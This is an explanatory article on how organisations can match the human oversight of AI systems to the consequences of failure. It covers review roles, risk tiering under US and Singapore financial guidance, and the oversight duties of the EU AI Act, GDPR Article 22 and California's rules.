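# Matching the oversight of AI systems to the consequences of their failure

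## What does it mean to oversee an AI system more than it technically needs?

Organisations use AI systems to settle insurance claims, rank job applicants, flag suspicious payments and, increasingly, carry out whole sequences of office work. Many of these systems can run from input to result with nobody watching, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, often assigns people to watch it anyway. The provider, which built or sold the system, is usually a different company. Added oversight is any checking that the system could technically run without. It takes staff time and slows the work, both of which automation was meant to improve, so a deployer needs a reason to add it.

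*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations that can look alike from outside. In some jobs, such as courtroom advocacy, people remain because AI still does the work worse than they do. In others, AI could do the task, but the law requires a human to answer for the result, or the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. For example, an AI tool can draft a company's accounts, but under the rules of India's accountancy institute only a human chartered accountant can certify them. The accountant's signature is oversight beyond what the task technically needs. The study's examples are illustrations rather than a representative sample, so they cannot show how common either situation is.

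### What a deployer stands to lose

A failure can cost a deployer a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit, or a halt in its own operations.

The largest recent penalty is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some accounts when the ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint, explained in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the process. Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final ruling as of October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated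 decision-making*.

Policyholders sued the American health insurer Cigna over PxDx, a procedure that compares the treatment on a claim with the diagnosis. They allege that Cigna used it to refuse claims without its doctors opening the files. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case proceed because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The allegations remain unproven, and Cigna says the procedure is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

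The example of disruption is less clear. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but that the reference later disappeared. Amazon told Fortune that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. According to the company's account in Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, an engineer caused that one incident by acting on inaccurate advice.

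If Amazon's account is right, the software's bad advice did damage only after an engineer acted on it, and the engineer was there to do the work, not to check the software.

### People the process needs and people who correct it

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort the people around an AI system by what would happen without them. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux call this role corrective and compare the person to a switch.

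Software can be designed to carry out a proposed action only once somebody approves it, or to carry it out unless somebody vetoes it within a time limit. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts these two arrangements one step apart, at levels five and six. Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between them, because if the employee goes to lunch, the software takes no action under the approval rule but carries out every proposed action under the veto rule.

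One person can hold both roles in the same system. In the example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (a gate) and can override the route the car picks (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and put in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to "substantially reduce AI-induced risks". Being on the loop is not enough to meet this definition. They concede that "substantially" is hard to pin down, since there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". Under their definition, an overseer need not intervene in every decision. Someone who watches a sound decision go through doesn't change it, but is valuable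 for what they would have done if it had been bad, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of whether oversight works.

Added oversight fits this scheme a little awkwardly. A deployer can take a system that runs well by itself and require an employee's signature before it proceeds. The process now needs the signature even though the software doesn't, so the employee who signs is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definitions. Whether that employee also oversees anything depends on what happens before the signature.

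### Why a compulsory click may check nothing

Extra oversight often involves very little review. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click after a low automated score. Although a human clicked in both cases, the rejected candidate may have had no meaningful human involvement. The Cigna lawsuit involves a similar allegation, based on figures from the news organisation ProPublica. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* gives those figures as more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If the figures are accurate, the refusals needed the doctors' approval, but it is hard to see how the doctors could have reviewed them.

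The reasons vary, and some lie more with the organisation than with the reviewer. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research. The system must let the reviewer override it. The reviewer must have the information to judge its decisions, be free to override them, and want to catch errors and protect the people affected.

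Poland's employment service missed several of these at once. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income, staff had the power and the understanding to stop a wrong debt notice. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without proper review, a problem that a better override button would not have fixed.

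*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which people still appear to be in control but have less actual control. Automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's output, makes the problem worse. The paper's proposed remedies include a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and access to the primary evidence, so that reviewers see more than the system's conclusion.

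Approval before action can still be worthwhile. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, accept that a person in the loop can control a system well if the arrangement is designed for that purpose and someone can give a substantive argument that it works. Baum and Laux suggest, from the structure of the arrangements rather than from measurements, that a prepared person who is able to stop the system may protect people better than perfunctory approval before it acts. They also see a risk in asking one employee to both run and oversee a process, because familiarity erodes critical distance. Where a deployer has nobody else to ask, they recommend that someone further up the organisation independently check for patterns across many decisions.

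### Preventing failures and finding them afterwards

That independent check usually comes too late to stop a particular mistake. Manheim and Homewood therefore distinguish oversight from control, which they define as operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failure, such as a programmed limit or an operator who can shut the system down. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to prevent the next one.

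Oversight and control overlap. An alarm that detects unusual behaviour prevents nothing unless somebody can then stop the system, so oversight that aims at prevention needs a control to act through. The label can also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of an automated production line is either part of the line, which then has a human in the loop, or a separate overseer who rejects faulty products. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight" more broadly to include both monitoring and intervention, and judges it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Added oversight also includes both, since a deployer worried about a fine or a lawsuit will want to prevent some errors and find the rest.

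Manheim and Homewood's narrower usage still helps show what late checking can achieve. Banks catch some fraud as it happens and some afterwards, in time to reverse the transaction. In these cases, checking later works nearly as well as checking first, provided that somebody recognises the error and the bank can undo it at an acceptable cost. Where the harm is permanent, a later check can still keep the failure from recurring, warn other firms, and push managers to take more care because they know that someone will look. However, a firm may prefer not to search thoroughly for its own failures, which weakens this kind of checking.

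Some systems need neither. Manheim and Homewood tentatively give the example of a text-adventure game whose underlying models already have their own safeguards. They add that developers can easily call a product harmless without thinking it through.

### Where checking can happen around a decision

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to settle 20,000 claims a month with no person involved, and 2% of the system's decisions are wrong. The insurer could add people at four points in the timeline.

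| Form of oversight | When it happens | What it would look like at the insurer | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-decision review | After the system produces a result, before the result takes effect | A claims handler reads the file, then approves or changes the result | The decision itself |
| Live monitoring | While the system runs | A supervisor watches claims go through and can pull one out or halt the system | Decisions not yet in effect |
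| Post-hoc verification | After individual decisions have taken effect | A checker reopens settled claims from the decision log, the stored record of inputs, outputs, actions and human interventions | The consequences, where the insurer can reverse them, and later decisions |
| Periodic review | On a schedule | A team examines how the system performs as a whole | Future decisions, through retraining, new limits or withdrawal |

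The most important distinction is between live monitoring and post-hoc verification. Baum and Laux separate the two by whether a person can act before the decision takes effect, not by how much time has passed. If the insurer held every result until Friday and released the batch only after a handler had read it, the handler would still be reviewing each decision before it took effect. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind because a person can still prevent the harm.

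Post-hoc verification and periodic review are easy to confuse because both look backwards and may use the same log. Verification checks whether a particular claim was right, while periodic review checks whether the system is still good enough and can detect a gradual decline that no single claim would reveal. Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which several people divide the work: a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a senior radiologist audits recorded diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the system's performance over time.

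Before the first claim arrives, the insurer might also limit how much the system may pay by itself, which Baum and Laux would call anticipatory oversight. They expect it to matter most for AI agents, systems that take actions in other software, because agents may act too fast and too often for anyone to review each step. Somebody still has to revisit the limit once real claims come in, though. Baum and Laux count a limit that nobody can revisit as part of the system's design, not as oversight.

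## How do organisations decide which AI systems need closer oversight?

An insurer that settles claims with AI probably also uses it for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising meetings, and it doesn't have the staff to check everything closely. One way to divide the effort is to list the systems, rate how serious a failure of each would be, sort them into tiers, and attach a form of oversight to each tier. Financial regulators in the United States and Singapore both issued guidance along these lines in 2026, though they differ on which systems it covers and what makes a system important.

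### Listing the systems

An organisation can only rate the systems it knows about, so it starts with an inventory. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), US bank regulators describe inventories as common practice and say a good one holds enough information for a bank to understand the risks of each model and of all its models together. Models bought from a provider belong in the inventory too, even though the provider may not share the code or underlying data.

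The definition of a model determines what goes in the inventory. SR 26-2 covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. It excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. An inventory based on this definition could miss software with serious consequences. Cigna, for example, denies that its PxDx procedure is powered by AI, but policyholders are suing over it. An organisation worried about lawsuits therefore has reason to list every automated decision, whether or not it considers the software AI.

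Staff may also use tools that nobody has listed. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), a manager at a national government ministry said that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. A list of officially purchased software could miss much of that use.

### Rating what depends on a system

Under SR 26-2, a bank judges a model's materiality, or how much the model matters to it, by exposure and purpose. Exposure is how significant the model's output is for the bank's business decisions, and the bank can measure it with figures such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose requires judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank above models that do neither. Either one can make a model highly material, so a model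 that affects little money may still need close attention if the bank uses it to produce a figure its regulator requires.

If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do no more than keep the model on the list, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models warrant "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight".

The regulators treat a model's complexity separately from its materiality, as part of its inherent risk, along with the quality of its data and the assumptions behind it. Overall risk depends on both inherent risk and materiality. A complicated model that nobody relies on can therefore be immaterial, and a bank can make an accurate model high-risk by using it for something it doesn't suit. For the same reason, two banks can reasonably rate similar models differently.

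### What the US guidance leaves out

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must therefore decide for itself how to control a chatbot or a payments agent, though the regulators still expect its general risk management to guide the decision.

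The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A bank can therefore choose its own way of rating models. However, under a footnote in the guidance, regulators can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said the agencies would ask for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued that request by early December 2026.

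Two American Banker pieces interpret the exclusion differently. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* emphasises that bankers must work out the problems of AI agents on their own. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes the exclusion to technology that changes too fast for a fixed framework, and argues that banks must still govern these tools. Both interpretations fit the text, which leaves banks responsible but gives them no method for meeting that responsibility.

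### Singapore's wider coverage

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. Institutions may phase them in, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, apply from 7 October 2027. Institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on life-cycle controls and institutional capabilities. An institution could therefore finish rating its systems a year before MAS expects all the controls that correspond to those ratings. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027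 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

The draft guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published in November 2025 set out three dimensions for rating AI systems, according to *From principles to practice*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Impact is what a failure would do to the institution, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, its application and its data. Reliance covers how much autonomy the system has and how far people oversee the process it supports. Tan and Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) both report that the final guidelines call for a risk-proportionate approach, but neither mentions the three dimensions, so it is unclear whether MAS kept them.

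ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms in Asia, objected in its response to the draft that complexity should not drive the rating, because risk comes from how a firm uses a system, how far the firm relies on it and what a failure would do. SR 26-2 comes close to this position, since it does not count complexity towards materiality. However, people may take longer to notice errors in a system that they can't easily test or explain, which gives a regulator some reason to count complexity.

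Rating a system partly by how much the firm relies on it could create a circular argument. If human oversight lowers the rating, and a lower rating justifies less oversight, a firm could cite its existing reviewers as a reason to have fewer of them. Perfunctory approval might also lower the rating without reducing the risk. MAS's draft partly avoids this by separating a system's materiality before controls from what remains after them, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore*, explains. Before an institution puts the system into use, the remaining risk must be within its risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept, according to Security Boulevard's *Singapore AI risk guidelines and capital resilience* (2026). The separation only helps if the firm is honest about how well its controls work.

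### From a rating to a form of oversight

SR 26-2 leaves each bank to decide what closer oversight involves. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a more explicit procedure that rates each system on two scales. Influence is the weight that the AI's output carries compared with other evidence, such as expert judgement. Consequence is the potential effect of a wrong decision. It depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether somebody would notice the error before it did harm. The two scales combine into a risk level:

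| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

Each risk level then gets a form of oversight. At the low end, the system runs by itself while people monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. At medium and medium-high risk, a person approves each output before it takes effect. At high risk, a person keeps primary authority over the decision and the AI only provides support.

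One of the three worked cases is a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications. The system gets the highest risk level because it has high influence over who gets credit and the consequences of a mistake are also high, including possible financial losses, regulatory penalties, reputational damage and violations of fair-lending rules. A loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision, considering exceptional circumstances such as a recent job change, and can pause the system if it turns out to be biased.

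The procedure is less exact than the grid makes it look. Elsewhere in the paper, Kandikatla and Radeljić say that credit approval typically needs a person in the loop, the form of oversight they assign to medium and medium-high risk. They include medium risk in their descriptions of both monitoring and prior approval, so a firm with a medium-risk system could choose whichever is cheaper.

The grid also does not account for whether people can provide the oversight it calls for. For a self-driving car's collision avoidance, Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend human confirmation or strict human authority. But Baum and Laux observe that emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to confirm. The practical options are to set limits and test the system beforehand, or not to use it. The three cases illustrate how the procedure sorts systems, but they do not show whether firms that follow it have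 fewer failures.

### Three systems rated side by side

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example also has a tool that summarises internal meetings and an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices. The table applies the US test of exposure and purpose, then Kandikatla and Radeljić's grid. The ratings are illustrative, and another firm could defend different ones.

| | Meeting summariser | Claims system | Payments agent |
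|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Small: few decisions rest on the notes | Large: 20,000 claims a month | Large: all the money it is able to send |
| Purpose | Saving staff time | Deciding what customers receive | Moving the company's money |
| Influence | Low: people who attended can correct the notes | High: the output is the decision | High: the agent acts on its own output |
| Consequence of an error | Low | Medium | High: the company may not get the money back |
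| Risk level | Low | Medium-high | High |
| Oversight under the grid | People monitor and step in when needed | A person approves each result | A person has the final say and can pause the system |

The summariser needs little attention as long as its use stays the same. Under MAS's draft, an institution could rely on basic policies alone to manage AI that isn't integrated into its business processes. But if managers began to use the notes as evidence in disciplinary hearings, somebody could lose their job because of an error. The tool would then need a new rating, even though the software hadn't changed. SR 26-2 recommends watching for this kind of change in models that a bank has set aside as immaterial.

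Under the grid, a handler would have to approve every result from the claims system. At five minutes each, 20,000 claims would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly eleven full-time employees. The insurer would lose much of the benefit of automation, and hurried handlers might start approving results without reading them. It could instead rate each kind of decision separately, rather than the whole system. Refusals and large payments might get pre-decision review, while small approvals go through and a checker examines some of them afterwards. If the claims were for medical treatment, a wrong refusal could do serious harm, so the insurer would have reason to rate refusals as high-consequence.

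The payments agent gets the highest rating because it acts by itself and some of its mistakes may be irreversible. The insurer could let it pay known suppliers up to a fixed amount and require a person's approval for anything else. MAS proposed a broadly similar approach in July 2026. Its safeguards could subject financial AI agents to more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

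If a bank used the same payments agent, the agent would fall outside the scope of SR 26-2. US regulators would therefore offer the bank no specific method for the system it most needs to rate carefully. The bank could still apply the test of exposure and purpose, since neither depends on how the software works.

### What organisations do in practice

Interview studies suggest that many organisations skip some of these steps. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations already used AI in core business processes. Thirteen described a rush to implement AI without properly considering or reducing the risks. Eleven mentioned too much reliance on good faith and assumptions, and eight mentioned a lack of tools for assessing AI systems.

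Ten of the 15 also saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility, while three mentioned that companies were forming AI councils or steering committees. Ten spoke of having to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. A deployer in that position can still rate how serious a failure would be, because that depends on how it uses the system, but it will struggle to judge how likely the failure is.

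These are the numbers of interviewees who raised each issue, and others may have agreed without mentioning it. The researchers found participants through their own professional networks, and seven of the 15 worked for companies that sell software as an online service. Some participants worked in marketing or customer support, where they might not see a formal risk assessment even if their company had done one. The study is good evidence that rushed adoption happens in established companies, but it can't show what share of companies it affects.

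Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including banking, insurance, defence and telecommunications. They asked how organisations come to trust software that contains generative AI or that people built with its help. They found four approaches, and many organisations used several at once:

- measuring results in use and correcting the system when they are poor
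- testing in stages before release
- accepting some variation in outputs as long as it stays within set bounds
- containing the AI so that it can do only limited damage

The choice depends partly on how soon an organisation would learn of a mistake. One interviewee, a developer of crew-planning software for airlines, relied on measuring results and found AI most valuable for handling disruptions in real time, where feedback arrives within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where it takes weeks. Measuring results also works badly when failures go unnoticed or a single error could be catastrophic. Kandikatla and Radeljić account for this in their rating by asking whether somebody would notice an error before it did harm, which isn't directly captured by exposure and purpose.

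Bosch and colleagues propose that the authority an organisation gives an AI system should match its means of checking that system. Too much authority creates danger, and too little slows the work for no benefit. An engineering consultant told them about engineers who had extended the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle without first repeating its controlled tests. In a test environment, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its fail-safe shut it down. The vehicle needed a fresh assessment once it had new abilities, just as the summariser would if managers put its notes to a new use.

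The researchers present this proposal as a hypothesis for others to test. They chose interviewees for variety and experience, so the study describes a range of practices but doesn't show how common each one is.

In March 2026, Singapore's MAS published a handbook with more detailed guidance on putting ratings into practice, which a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms had helped to develop. It makes 17 broad recommendations, each with specific practices that a firm can adapt to its own business, according to Hogan Lovells. The handbook covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), and comes with a supplement of case studies. Firms that volunteer to help write such a handbook probably take more care than most, so their experience is better evidence of what firms can do than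 of what they usually do.

### Can firms rate themselves honestly?

The people who want to use a system often know it best, but they gain from a low rating because it means less work and an earlier launch. Security Boulevard reports that, under MAS's draft, a designated control function makes the final decision on ratings. The US regulators recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, the independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed.

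These safeguards help, but the people who challenge the ratings may still work for the firm whose costs they would raise. Outsiders can face pressure too. Two of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance. A regulator that inspects the ratings would be a stronger check. Hogan Lovells thinks MAS is increasingly likely to assess AI governance in routine inspections. In the US, a bank will not be criticised just because its ratings depart from SR 26-2, so more depends on the people who challenge the ratings internally.

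### Small failures that add up

Rating the consequences of one decision at a time can miss the combined effect of many errors. At an error rate of 2%, the insurer's claims system makes 400 wrong decisions a month, each of which might look minor. The US concept of exposure partly addresses this by including the size of the portfolio that a model affects. Kandikatla and Radeljić's grid doesn't explicitly include volume, so a firm using it would need to rate the consequences of a month's errors as well as those of a single error.

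Rating each system separately also fails to show the combined risk across systems. Suppose a firm has 40 systems in its lowest tier, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

If all 40 systems run on the same AI model and fail only when that model fails, the average number of failures is still 0.4 a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 40 fail at once. A firm that could easily handle one failure might not have the staff to handle 40.

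SR 26-2 asks banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, including dependencies between models and their reliance on common data, assumptions or methods. To do this, a firm would need to record in its inventory which underlying model and provider each AI system depends on. It could then rate a shared model separately, probably in a higher tier than the systems that use it.

Safeguards can also share the weaknesses of the system they check. A telecommunications architect told Bosch and colleagues that when AI generates both a system and its safeguards, a different AI system should generate each. Otherwise the safeguards may repeat the mistakes they should catch, much as a programmer who tests their own code may overlook their own misunderstanding.

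### Harms that a firm should not trade against cost

A more basic objection is that tiering treats every harm as something to weigh against the cost of preventing it. SR 26-2 defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences", so discrimination against a loan applicant counts only if it also costs money. MAS's draft also includes the impact on customers and others, but a firm could still assign a low tier to a system that wrongs a few people if the total impact looks small. People who regard fair treatment as a right would say that each person is owed it, however little a violation costs the firm.

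Supporters of tiering can reply that reviewers have limited time. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that putting a person in the loop of every AI system may be slow and burdensome. Reviewers who have to approve meeting notes have less time to check loan refusals. A firm can also combine tiers with a minimum, such as meaningful human review for any system that can refuse someone a job, a loan or medical care, whatever its score. The EU's AI Act does something similar by classing certain uses as high-risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić also want firms to assess how any high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before deploying it.

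A minimum level of review answers the objection only if review works. Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, argued in 2022 that people cannot provide the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms". On this view, putting a bad system in a high oversight tier can do harm by making it look safe. It would be right not to use some systems at all, but Kandikatla and Radeljić's grid doesn't include that option. MAS's draft does, since an institution should not deploy a system whose remaining risk exceeds the institution's risk appetite, but its own board and senior management set that appetite.

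## Which laws penalise weak oversight of AI?

Regulators can penalise a financial institution for weak oversight of AI even if its board has accepted the risk. As of December 2026, the largest penalties in Europe for a lack of oversight come from data protection law, which has applied since 2018. The EU's AI Act describes an overseer's job in more detail, but its duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. New rules in California and Colorado are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit may delay enforcement in Colorado.

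### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes oversight duties for particular uses of AI, regardless of how a firm rates its own systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't list settling claims. The hypothetical insurer would therefore probably owe none of the high-risk duties for its claims system, even if it rated that system among its most important.

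Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
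- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for some police and border uses.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, because a provider can build in an override but can't make the deployer's managers allow its use. Poland's employment service, where some managers forbade overrides, would have struggled to meet this standard. However, the Article doesn't set a maximum workload or a minimum time per decision. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each result, so a deployer could comply through live monitoring if that suited the system and its instructions.

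Deployers also have to follow the provider's instructions, keep logs, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

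Under Article 99, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large firm with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For a large firm with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and a 2026 amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", the EU's category for firms slightly above that size. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

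Actual fines may be much smaller than the maximum. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the firm was negligent, and what technical and organisational measures it had in place. Good oversight can therefore reduce the fine for a breach, as well as making a breach less likely.

### The AI Act's new dates

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. It did not change Articles 14 and 26. Article 99 has applied since August 2025, so the fines for deployers exist in law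 before the duties they enforce.

An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider has put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Selling one unit before then is enough to exempt the whole type and model, so the exemption could also cover a customer who buys the same design later. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

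The European Union also softened a duty, in force since February 2025, that required providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The softened duty still gives a deployer a reason to train its reviewers before 2027, though a weaker one than Article 26 will give.

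### When a reviewer changes which rules apply

The AI Act requires oversight of the systems it covers. Under other laws, whether the rules apply depends partly on human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

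If a person takes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. This creates an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little. A proper review of the insurer's 20,000 monthly claims would take about 1,670 hours, but approving each with a ten-second click would take about 56. If the click were enough, the insurer could avoid Article 22 in about 3% of the time.

European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, writing that a firm "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 includes a similar rule in the statute itself, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The click to reject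 in the ICO's hiring example would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a bank refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would fall outside Article 22 and the bank might not be able to explain a score that another company had calculated. Having an employee make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

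The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance is "strong". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This creates a problem for firms with accurate systems. Baum and Laux point out that a good overseer may rarely need to intervene, but a regulator could read a low override rate as a sign that the reviewer just follows the score. These firms need other evidence of real review, such as records of what the reviewer read and why they agreed.

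### California's definition of human involvement

California's rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology" that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. A business that uses it must give notice beforehand, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. A tool falls outside the rules if a person is sufficiently involved. Under the regulation's test, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, that person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

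The test is narrower than the state's privacy regulator first proposed. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which would have included many tools whose users still decide for themselves. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition to technology used without human involvement, to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. The agency also removed insurance from the list of significant decisions, so the hypothetical insurer's claims system would probably fall outside these rules even with no reviewer. It also dropped a proposal that firms consider, in their risk assessments, the need for human involvement.

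The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* that businesses "cannot rely on nominal human review to avoid compliance". A business whose reviewer does not meet the rules' test for human review must describe that person's role to consumers, according to the National Law Review. Spreadsheets are normally exempt from the rules, but not if they replace human decision-making.

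The main weakness is that each business decides for itself whether its reviewers pass the test. Nobody has to approve that judgement in advance, and the test sets no minimum time for a review. A firm with untrained reviewers might claim the exception and wait to see whether the agency investigates. In 2025, the maximum fine was $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 for an intentional one. If the agency counted each of 10,000 rejected job applicants as a separate unintentional violation, the maximum would be about $26.6 million.

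Firms needn't offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision, as another National Law Review article explains. This could be much cheaper than reviewing every decision beforehand if few people appeal, but it protects only those who realise that something went wrong and ask for a review.

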